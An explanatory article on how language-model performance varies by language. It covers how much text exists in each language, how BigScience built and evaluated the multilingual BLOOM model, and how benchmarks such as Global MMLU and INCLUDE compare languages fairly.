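# Multilingual language models and how AI performance varies with language

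## What is a multilingual language model, and which languages have enough text?

A multilingual language model is a single AI system that reads and writes many languages. ChatGPT and its competitors are examples, since someone can type a question in Polish or Tamil and get an answer in that language. The best-known open attempt to deliberately build a large multilingual model was BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but only a few hundred appear on web pages. Which languages a model can handle therefore depends first on how much digital text exists in each.

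### How one model comes to hold many languages

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1 and divides the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

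The model calculates the probabilities using numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the builders run a huge body of text through the model. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log *p*. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It turns a text predictor into an assistant or a tool for one job.

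This procedure does not distinguish between languages. The total penalty is a sum over tokens in every language, so a language that supplies one token in 2,000 also supplies roughly one in 2,000 of the corrections. The model needs no language setting, because after ten Spanish words the likely next tokens are also Spanish. Much of what the model has to learn recurs across languages, including numerals, names, loanwords, facts about the world, and the usual structure of a recipe or news report. A correction prompted by a French text can therefore also improve predictions in Italian.

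Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and has 50,000 labelled reviews in English but none in Italian. It takes a model already trained on plenty of raw text in both languages and fine-tunes it on the English reviews alone. The model can then sort Italian reviews, usually somewhat less accurately than English ones but far better than by guessing.

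Joshi, Santy and colleagues observed in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) that a multilingual model needs raw text in every language but labelled examples in only some, because what it learns in one language can transfer to others. They were less hopeful about languages with hardly any raw text, which this kind of training leaves further behind. They also suspected that transfer works badly for languages with grammatical features not found in any language with plenty of data. Their example was Amharic, which has nine such features, while Arabic, a larger Semitic relative, has none. In a 2019 test, a system matching English sentences to their translations got 61% of Amharic sentences wrong and 8% of Arabic ones. But Amharic also has far less text than Arabic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grammar.

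### Multilingual by design and multilingual by accident

Many models became multilingual without anyone planning it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from text that was about 93% English by word count, but could hold a passable conversation in French or German. Even a dataset filtered for English contains some text in other languages, including quoted passages, bilingual forum threads and pages that the filter misclassified. If such text makes up 1% of a trillion tokens, that is ten billion tokens, more than many languages have on the whole web.

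Developers of a multilingual model choose the languages beforehand, fit the tokenizer to all of them and set the mixture of text by hand. They usually sample each language in proportion to *p* raised to a power α, where *p* is the language's share of the available text and α is between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps the original mixture, and an α of 0 gives every language the same amount. At α = 0.3, a language with a thousandth as much text as English gets about an eighth as much training, but the model then trains on the same few pages of that language again and again.

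Only a few such models came before BLOOM. Google released multilingual BERT in November 2018, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. It learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, which made it good at classifying text but poor at writing it. Facebook's XLM-R (November 2019) kept the fill-in task, covered 100 languages and replaced Wikipedia with a much larger body of crawled web pages, using the exponent of 0.3. Its developers also coined the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of quality that occurs when more languages share a model of fixed size. Google's mT5 followed in October 2020 with 101 languages and up to 13 billion parameters. It could write because it was trained to regenerate whole missing stretches of text. Facebook's parent company, Meta, published XGLM in December 2021. XGLM predicted the next token, as today's chatbots do, and had up to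 7.5 billion parameters but covered only 30 languages.

Today's large commercial models fall between the two kinds. English still dominates the web text they learn from, but their makers put extra work into a selected group of other languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, puts ten in its top tier because every major laboratory trains and tests its models specifically on them. This work can partly make up for a shortage of text. Korean and Arabic are in the top tier even though they have fewer web pages than Czech and Indonesian, which are in lower tiers.

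### Six classes of languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if it has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training and testing, and low-resource if it has little of either. Neither term has a set threshold. The closest thing to a common scale is from Joshi and colleagues, who in 2020 sorted about 2,500 languages into six groups. They used the number of Wikipedia pages in each language as a measure of raw text, and counted its labelled datasets in two large catalogues, one American and one European.

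| Class | What the languages have | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | about 28 | 1.1 billion |
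| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 and 1 together cover 97% of the languages and about two billion people. Joshi and colleagues compared Dutch with Somali to show that a language's number of speakers does not determine how much data it has. By their figures, Dutch had 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogues listed 69 datasets that included Dutch and 2 that included Somali.

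The scale is crude because it counts each dataset as one unit regardless of size and counts Wikipedia articles regardless of how they were written. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3, but a bot wrote most of the millions of articles in its Wikipedia. Since 2020, Hugging Face, the website where most developers now share models and data, has also partly displaced the catalogues. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) redid the classification in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, and the top class still had only seven languages. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) compared the revised classes with the holdings of Hugging Face. The typical number of resources there rose sharply from each class to the next, and at least three quarters of the class 0 languages had none.

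The classes, though crude, are still related to how well current models understand a language. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in English and in 16 other languages from classes 0 to 4. Comprehension tended to drop further below its English level in the lower classes, with a rank correlation of −0.59. There were many exceptions. For example, comprehension dropped less in Swahili than in Portuguese.

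### Speakers and text come apart

A language's share of the web can differ widely from its share of the world's speakers. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), about 19% of the world's people speak English, but 45% of web addresses lead to English pages. Chinese is spoken by 15% of people (counting Mandarin only) and accounts for 5% of addresses. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted languages' web presence against their number of speakers and found that languages of poorer countries have few web addresses, even where hundreds of millions of people speak them.

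Those web figures come from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that is the starting point for much pretraining text. Burkert and colleagues compare each language's number of speakers with its share of a Common Crawl snapshot from March 2026. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
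| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 1 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 3.8 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.005 |

A language can be short of text because few people speak it, as with Icelandic, or because its many speakers publish little text in it, as with Tagalog. Tamil has 230 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only slightly more web pages. Icelandic has more web pages per speaker than English, but a model learns from the total, and the total for Icelandic is less than a thousandth of that for English.

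These shares depend on how languages are detected and counted. Common Crawl assigns each page its main language with an automatic detector that can identify only 160 languages, so most of the world's languages cannot appear in the count. The detector is also applied only to ordinary web pages. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which may make Tamil look worse off than it is. Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet, so that bias cannot explain its position. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, counts whole sites rather than pages and found English on 49.7% of websites in June 2026. All of these differences are much smaller than the gaps in the table.

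About 7.6% of the world's people speak Hindi. Its share of Common Crawl is only about 0.2%, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages. Yet the World Bank report cites an estimate that 7.6% of YouTube videos are in Hindi, matching its share of speakers. This suggests that Hindi speakers do publish online in their language, but far more in speech than in writing. Tagalog has 80 million speakers but also little text online, because people in the Philippines write mostly in English on the web, as Burkert and colleagues note.

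Government support also affects which languages developers build models for. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models on Hugging Face for each language. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin had ten models for about 85 million speakers. The languages with surprisingly many models were mostly European, including several Saami languages of Finland, which Occhini and colleagues attributed to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin and Ancient Greek also had surprisingly many. These counts reflect differences in the effort put into each language, but they don't measure whether the models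 work.

### How many languages have enough?

The number of languages with enough text depends on what counts as enough, and the available cut-offs give anywhere from 7 to 155. Joshi and colleagues count seven languages with abundant text and abundant labelled data. Adding their classes 3 and 4 brings the number to about 53. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which presents a training dataset with text in 2,282 languages, classes 155 of them as high- or medium-resource. Occhini and colleagues set no threshold, but when they ranked languages by how many models each has, the count fell gradually down to about the 116th language, Maithili, and much more steeply after it. Nearly all the languages above that break are official languages of a state or an international body, and have schools, publishers and civil services that routinely produce text.

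About 50 to 150 languages seem to have enough raw text, and far fewer have enough labelled data. Larger figures usually count every language listed, however little text it has. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found 7,934 languages in the labels of text datasets on Hugging Face, more than most estimates of the number of living languages. Only 306 of them had any dataset in that language alone, and 97 of those had just one.

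## How was BLOOM built, and how well did it handle its languages?

BLOOM was a language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. A volunteer collaboration built it on a French public supercomputer in 2021 and 2022, using text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. It translated well between languages that had tens of gigabytes of training text. It also translated well from Swahili, which had a quarter of a gigabyte, but less well into Swahili. Its translations into Yoruba, which had less than a tenth of a gigabyte, were useless.

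### The BigScience project

BigScience began in May 2021 as a one-year research workshop. Hugging Face and a group of French language-technology researchers had won a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government, and they soon opened the project to anyone who wanted to join. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) count over 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released. The project aimed to build a model of GPT-3's size that researchers outside the big companies could inspect and use. Le Scao and colleagues write that before BigScience, the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China was EleutherAI, another open collective.

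BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022 as an open-weight model. Anyone may download its parameters and run or build on the model free of charge, but the licence forbids 13 kinds of use that the project considered harmful. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence.

### Choosing the languages

The organisers started with eight of the world's most spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers to work on them. On the advice of language communities, they then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa, and widened Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. They also let any group of three or more fluent participants add a language if the group committed to selecting the sources and guiding the processing. This requirement guarded against bad data, because automatic language detectors mislabel a lot of text in small languages, and a team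 that can't read a language won't notice the errors.

The rule also made the list depend on who volunteered. It includes Basque, Catalan, Fon (from Benin) and Chitumbuka (from Malawi and Zambia). It leaves out German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Italian, although German and Japanese are among the seven languages that Joshi and colleagues put in their top class for digital resources. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), some of whom had worked on BLOOM, attribute the omissions mainly to having too few people to check a language's data and too little text that the project had permission to use. They stress that both shortages were accidents of who took part, and that other groups could add more languages later. The figure of 46 is slightly high because it counts Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately.

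### What went into ROOTS

BigScience called its training corpus ROOTS. It holds 1.61 terabytes of text, distributed very unevenly.

| Language or group | Text in ROOTS | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 GB | 16% |
| French | 208 GB | 13% |
| Programming languages (13) | 175 GB | 11% |
| Hindi | 25 GB | 1.5% |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 GB | 0.006% |
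| All Niger-Congo languages (21) | about 0.4 GB | 0.03% |
| Chitumbuka | 170 kilobytes | 0.00001% |

Almost half of BLOOM's 46 languages belong to the Niger-Congo family, but together they make up only about 0.03% of the training text. Swahili and Yoruba account for three quarters of that, while the Chitumbuka text is about as long as a novella. BLOOM therefore had too little text to learn much of perhaps 20 languages.

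Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that about 62% of the corpus came from sources that participants had picked by hand. The project ran hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. Participants there listed datasets, archives and websites for their languages, which produced a catalogue of 252 sources. Others proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical spread of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. BigScience extracted the text of these sites from pages stored in 18 snapshots of Common Crawl instead of crawling the sites itself. It also asked permission to use some sources, such as the French newspaper *Le Monde*.

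The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of Common Crawl pages sorted by language. Laurençon and colleagues added it because they were otherwise about a third short of the text they wanted for their computing budget, and because earlier large models had relied so heavily on crawled pages that a model trained without them would have been hard to compare with those models. They used OSCAR only for the 13 languages whose filters native speakers had set, none of which was a Niger-Congo language. The rule protected small languages from bad data but also kept them from getting any of this extra text, though it's unclear how much usable text OSCAR had in them.

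### Filtering and deduplication

BigScience wanted text "written by humans for humans" and did not try to judge its content or grammar. A program took several measurements of each OSCAR document and discarded the document if any of them crossed a threshold. Documents failed if they repeated characters or words too often, contained too many special characters (a sign of leftover page code), or were too short. They also failed if they had too few grammatical words such as "the" and "of", since pages stuffed with keywords for search engines tend to lack them. Another filter counted words typical of pornographic spam, using lists that contributors wrote for their own languages. The last filter rejected text so improbable that it was unlikely to be natural language.

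Because a filter threshold that works in one language can be wrong in another, native speakers set the thresholds for their own languages, using a tool that displayed which documents each setting would remove. The filters together removed 17% of the English documents, 5% of the Basque and 49% of the Bengali. The percentages alone don't show whether Bengali web pages contain more junk or the Bengali speakers were stricter.

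The team then deduplicated the data, because repeated text wastes training time and makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. They first compared compact fingerprints of whole documents and found that only 0.7% were near copies of another. Long documents often matched by accident, however, so for those above 6,000 characters they searched for long identical passages instead. This method showed that about 22% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. They also used pattern-matching rules to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar personal details from the OSCAR text.

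### A tokenizer for 46 languages

A multilingual model has to divide its tokenizer's vocabulary among its languages. If a language gets few entries, the tokenizer breaks its words into many short pieces. BigScience tested vocabularies of about 150,000 and 250,000 entries and chose 250,680, several times as many as in GPT-3's tokenizer, which was built for English. It created the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges frequent neighbours into longer tokens. Because any text is a sequence of bytes, BLOOM's tokenizer can represent any language, though not always efficiently.

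The BLOOM team checked its tokenizer by measuring fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and comparing it with the fertility of tokenizers made for a single language. The team aimed for fertility no more than 10 percentage points worse in any language.

| Language | Single-language tokenizer | BLOOM's tokenizer | Change | Change as printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.30 | 1.17 | −10% | −11% |
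| English | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish | 1.12 | 1.16 | +4% | +3% |
| Chinese | 1.50 | 1.58 | +5% | +5% |
| Hindi | 1.07 | 1.18 | +10% | +9% |
| Arabic | 1.16 | 1.34 | +16% | +13% |

The last two columns differ because Le Scao and colleagues divided each difference by BLOOM's own fertility, whereas a change from a baseline is usually divided by the baseline, here the single-language figure. Hindi is right at the limit of the target, and Arabic misses it on either calculation, although Le Scao and colleagues write that they chose the larger vocabulary to reach the target.

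Arabic text becomes 16% longer in tokens, which is a modest handicap. The check's bigger weakness is that it covers only six languages, all with plenty of text and their own tokenizers to compare against. It includes none of the African languages. The tokenizer learned its vocabulary from text in the same proportions as the training data, so those languages had very little influence on which tokens it contains.

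### The training run

Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors, or just over a million processor-hours. One or two processors failed in a typical week, and spare machines took over. The ROOTS training corpus contains about 341 billion tokens, and training made roughly one pass through it.

BLOOM trained on its corpus once, so each language's share of the training matched its share of the text. This is equivalent to an exponent of 1 in the sampling rule that builders of multilingual models use. English therefore got about 5,400 times as much training as Yoruba. With the exponent of 0.3 that Facebook used for XLM-R, the ratio would have been about 13 to 1. But the model would then have trained on each Yoruba page about 400 times as often as on each English page, and that much repetition mostly makes a model memorize the text.

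While BLOOM was in training, a group at DeepMind published evidence that almost every large model of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text it had read. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the final loss, which is the average −log *p* penalty per token:

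*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best compromise is to increase *N* and *D* in about equal proportion, which gives around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

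BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter. In response to the new results, its builders trained it on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which brought the total to 366 billion. For a model with 175 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 3.7 trillion tokens in one place and over 4.2 trillion in another, so BLOOM was trained on a tenth of the recommended amount or less. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of BLOOM's computing budget would have been a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the text in ROOTS, so BigScience would have needed a much bigger corpus or several passes through the one it had.

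The shortage applies only to the full-size model. BigScience also trained five smaller versions, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same 341 billion tokens. The largest of these had 48 tokens per parameter, well above the rule.

### How well BLOOM translated

Translation is the most informative test of BLOOM's languages because one set of sentences covers nearly all of them. Le Scao and colleagues used Flores-101, a collection of English sentences that translators put into 100 other languages. They gave BLOOM one example translation before each sentence and scored the output in spBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation. They compared BLOOM with M2M-100, a much smaller model (615 million parameters) that Facebook built only for translation. The Galician rows come from *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language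 Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023), a fuller study of the same experiments.

| From | To | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| English | Hindi | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Hindi | English | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| English | Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Swahili | English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English | Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Yoruba | English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Swahili | Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Galician | Portuguese | 32.2 | 34.8 |
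| Portuguese | Galician | 27.1 | 33.8 |

For languages with plenty of text, BLOOM matched or beat M2M-100, a specialised translation system, although BLOOM hadn't been trained specifically to translate. It beat M2M-100 by 7 points when translating from Swahili into English, but lost by 6 when translating from English into Swahili. Writing a sentence takes fuller knowledge of a language than understanding one, because every word and ending has to be right. When translating into English, BLOOM could also draw on the 485 gigabytes of English in its training data. The test also favours translation into English, because the Flores sentences were originally written in English.

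The Yoruba translations scored between 1 and 4, which means they had almost nothing in common with the reference translations. Bawden and Yvon call such output meaningless. M2M-100 did no better, so the failure isn't evidence that a general language model is the wrong tool for Yoruba.

Le Scao and colleagues link these poor results to a lack of text, and write that Swahili and Yoruba had fewer than 50,000 tokens each. Bawden and Yvon repeat the figure, but it can't be right, because Le Scao and colleagues' own inventory of ROOTS lists 236 million bytes of Swahili and 90 million of Yoruba. At the corpus average of 4.7 bytes per token, that is about 50 million tokens of Swahili and 19 million of Yoruba. Perhaps someone wrote thousands instead of millions. A reader who trusts the figure would conclude that BLOOM learned to translate from Swahili after seeing almost none of it, when it had seen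 the equivalent of several hundred books.

BLOOM translated surprisingly well from Galician, which isn't one of its 46 languages, and nearly matched M2M-100. This is probably cross-lingual transfer from Portuguese, which is very similar to Galician and makes up 79 gigabytes of ROOTS. BLOOM was again weaker at translating into the language than from it.

BLOOM also did well with Italian, another language not officially included, scoring 31.4 from Italian into French. Transfer may be only part of the explanation, because Bawden and Yvon cite an estimate that about 0.33% of ROOTS is Italian that got in by accident. If that's roughly right, the corpus has around 5 gigabytes of Italian, some twenty times as much as its Swahili. The official list was therefore a poor guide to what BLOOM could do, and Bawden and Yvon conclude that the results raise the question of "what it means to be a BLOOM language".

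### Why the worked example mattered

All the scores in the table depend on that one worked example. Without it, BLOOM scored 2.8 from English into French instead of 45.0. Bawden and Yvon found two faults in the outputs. BLOOM often translated the sentence correctly and then kept going, adding versions in Spanish, German and Italian until it reached the length limit. When they cut everything after the first translation, BLOOM's score from Hindi into English without an example rose from 3.4 to 30.2. BLOOM also sometimes answered in the wrong language. On a different test set, about a fifth of its translations into Hindi weren't in Hindi when it had no example, compared with 3% when it had one.

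BLOOM behaved in these ways because it had only learned to continue text. A web page that gives a sentence in two languages may well go on to give it in a third, and BLOOM had not been trained to stop after the one translation the user wanted.

### BLOOMZ and its instruction data

To make BLOOM follow instructions, BigScience fine-tuned it on 13 billion tokens of tasks with their answers, and called the result BLOOMZ. For example, a task might be to translate "Je t'aime" into English, with "I love you" as the answer. Training penalized the model only for errors in predicting the answer's tokens, so it learned to produce answers and then stop.

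The tasks came from a collection called xP3, which Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues describe in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022). It combines 83 datasets for 16 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation, in the same 46 languages as ROOTS. English makes up 39% of it. The instructions are in English even where the text isn't. For Twi and a number of other African languages, xP3 contains only translation tasks, because no other labelled data was available.

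Fine-tuning helped a lot. Without worked examples, the original BLOOM did little better than guessing on multilingual tests of reasoning. BLOOMZ, the fine-tuned version, scored 73% on XCOPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event and guessing scores 50%. It scored 53% on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and guessing scores 33%.

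Muennighoff and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of BLOOM on English tasks alone. Through cross-lingual transfer, it scored over 50% higher than the original BLOOM on sentence completion in other languages, so labelled data in those languages wasn't strictly necessary to improve performance there. BLOOMZ still generally did better in languages with more raw text in ROOTS.

BLOOMZ's score on XNLI fell from 53% to 40% when people translated the instructions from English into the language of each test. A variant fine-tuned partly on machine-translated instructions scored about 3 points higher than BLOOMZ with the translated instructions, but 4 points lower with the English ones. BLOOMZ also tended to give short answers, because most answers in xP3 are a sentence or less. Its solutions to programming problems were 70% shorter than BLOOM's, and it solved slightly fewer of the problems. Forcing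 it to write a minimum number of tokens improved its score on one translation task by 9 points.

Muennighoff and colleagues made mT0 by fine-tuning Google's mT5 on the same tasks as BLOOMZ. mT0 has 13 billion parameters to BLOOMZ's 176 billion, yet it scored higher than BLOOMZ on most of the tests, with 81% on XCOPA. They attribute this to mT5's different design and to its longer pretraining on a trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as BLOOM had. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size.

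Some of mT0's results seem too high, however. Bawden and Yvon report that it scored 67.7 from English into Hindi on Flores-101, more than twice BLOOM's score even when BLOOM was given an example. On an older set of news sentences, mT0 scored only 11.2 in the same direction. The translation exercises in xP3 include sentences from Flores-200, the enlarged edition of Flores-101, so mT0 had probably been trained on some of the test material or on closely related sentences.

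### Other tests of BLOOM's languages

The African languages also ranked at the bottom in tests of abilities other than translation. Le Scao and colleagues trained a version of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM to sort sentences by meaning and tested it on requests to a voice assistant. It identified the right category for 70% of requests in English, 67% in French and 50% in Swahili, the lowest of the 15 languages reported. They also tested whether BLOOM's internal states contained grammatical information, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. Bengali, Wolof and Yoruba had the lowest scores out of 17 languages. Bengali's low score is unexpected, since ROOTS contains nearly 19 gigabytes of Bengali text.

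In English, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 on HELM, a broad set of tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models in 2022. It was less accurate than newer English-focused models, including Meta's OPT, which had almost the same number of parameters. On a smaller set of English tasks that Le Scao and colleagues ran, BLOOM and OPT did about equally well. These comparisons can't show how much English ability BLOOM lost by learning other languages, because BLOOM and OPT also differed in their training data.

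*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM with bigram models, which are among the simplest language models. A bigram model predicts each token from the previous token alone, using counts of how often one follows the other. The researchers gave each model the first half of a Flores sentence and measured the probability it assigned to the real second half. The bigram models did better than BLOOM in 20 of its 46 languages. Small neural models, each trained on one language and with at most 125 million parameters, did better than BLOOM in 32.

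BLOOM probably lost to the small single-language models mainly because of its training data, ROOTS. Chang and colleagues collected up to a gigabyte of text per language, while ROOTS has less than 50 megabytes in each of 20 African languages. Those are likely to be most of the languages where BLOOM did worse. Chang and colleagues tested only the smaller BLOOM, and the full-size one might have done better. Models are also used for more than predicting text, and the small single-language models did barely better than guessing on tests of reasoning.

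### Adding languages afterwards

Yong and colleagues tested whether they could add missing languages to BLOOM without the expense of retraining it from scratch. They tried German, Russian, Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Thai, Korean and Guarani, an indigenous language of South America. For most of these, they deliberately used only 100,000 text samples per language. They compared two main approaches on versions of BLOOM with up to 7.1 billion parameters. One continued pretraining on the new language, which changes all the parameters. The other froze the model and trained small extra layers, called adapters, inserted between the existing ones.

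Continued pretraining and adapters both improved results in the new languages. Continued pretraining worked best for the smallest model, while adapters worked better from 3 billion parameters upwards and used fewer resources. BLOOM had no official training in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai or Korean script, but this was not a serious obstacle. The amount of text mattered much more. Results in Guarani, for which the team had only 30,000 sentences, improved only in the larger models and remained poor. For BLOOMZ, including the new language among the fine-tuning tasks worked best.

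Adding a language after pretraining works well when text is easy to find, as with German and Russian, but it helps much less with languages like Guarani, which need help most. At larger sizes, even the improved models generally remained behind mT0, whose pretraining data included all of these languages except Guarani.

### BLOOM compared with present models

BLOOM is far behind current models. Chang and colleagues tested some small models on choosing grammatical sentences in 74 languages, where guessing would get 50%. The smallest BLOOM, with 560 million parameters, got 64%. Google's Gemma 3 got 72% with half as many parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 got 77% with about twice as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLOOM, which was not officially trained on many of the 74 languages, but that limited coverage is also one of its disadvantages today.

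The amount of training text has changed even more. Builders now routinely go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times as much text as BLOOM was trained on, for a model less than a twentieth of BLOOM's size.

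## How can performance in different languages be compared fairly?

If a model scores 80% on a test in English and 60% on the same test in Swahili, its language gap is 20 points. Part of that gap may come from the test rather than the model. The Swahili questions may contain translation errors, for example, or an AI grader may mark Swahili answers by a different standard. Researchers usually translate an English test, write new questions in each language, or change only the language of a passage the model has to read. These designs measure different things, so a model can do well in a language on one test and badly on another.

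### Translating an English test

A parallel test has the same content in every language, and translating an existing test is the cheapest way to make one. A common source is MMLU, a set of exam questions written in English. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions in 42 languages, including English.

Global MMLU ran all its questions through Google Translate. Professionals then corrected questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers did the same in 11 more languages. For another ten, it used professional translations published by OpenAI. The remaining 16 languages, including Hausa, Shona and Somali, have only machine translations. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the translations they checked, though some edits only improved fluency. Volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language, so most of the Amharic test, for example,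 is still Google's wording. A low score in Shona or Amharic may therefore partly reflect bad translation.

Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, and the annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. These made up 68% of the humanities questions but were rare in science and mathematics. Of the questions that depended on a single region, 84.9% were about North America or Europe, and of those that depended on a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture. About a quarter of MMLU therefore depends on Western knowledge, slightly less than the 28% given in the paper's introduction.

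A translated question about American law shows whether a model can use in Swahili what it knows in English, but not whether it knows Kenyan or Tanzanian law, which a Swahili speaker is more likely to ask about. The choice of questions can also change which model looks best. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the culture-dependent questions alone, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank compared with the full sample, versus 3.4 on the remaining questions. Some of that difference is expected, because the remaining questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine its ranking.

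### Writing questions in each language

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages, collected from exams in 52 countries. The exams include school, university, professional licensing and driving tests. Software extracted the questions, and native speakers corrected them against the original documents.

The INCLUDE benchmark tests whether a model knows what people in a country have to know. But its scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, because a Greek history exam may be harder than a Persian driving test.

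*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) pairs every question with an English translation. The new version, from November 2026, has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Yoruba, it probably has the knowledge but has trouble with Yoruba. If it fails in both, it may lack the knowledge.

The four commercial models in the study did better in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English. Most of the open-weight models did better in English. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model may recall local facts more easily in the language it learned them in, though translation quality could produce the same pattern. Gemini also did better in the original languages, by 81.1% to 75.5%, on subjects such as mathematics and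 physics, where local knowledge shouldn't matter. That suggests that the English versions, which GPT-5.5 produced without a full human check, had problems, or that Gemini had been trained on some of the original exams.

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) varies the language of a question separately from the country it concerns, so a question about American sports teams can be in a language other than English.

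*Global PIQA* (2025) uses both native and translated questions to test everyday practical knowledge, such as how to prepare a dish or what an object can be used for. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to it. The native part has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, supplied by speakers of that variety. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and about 60% of the questions involve local foods, customs or other cultural details. The translated part has 103 questions, each with four possible answers, in 131 varieties.

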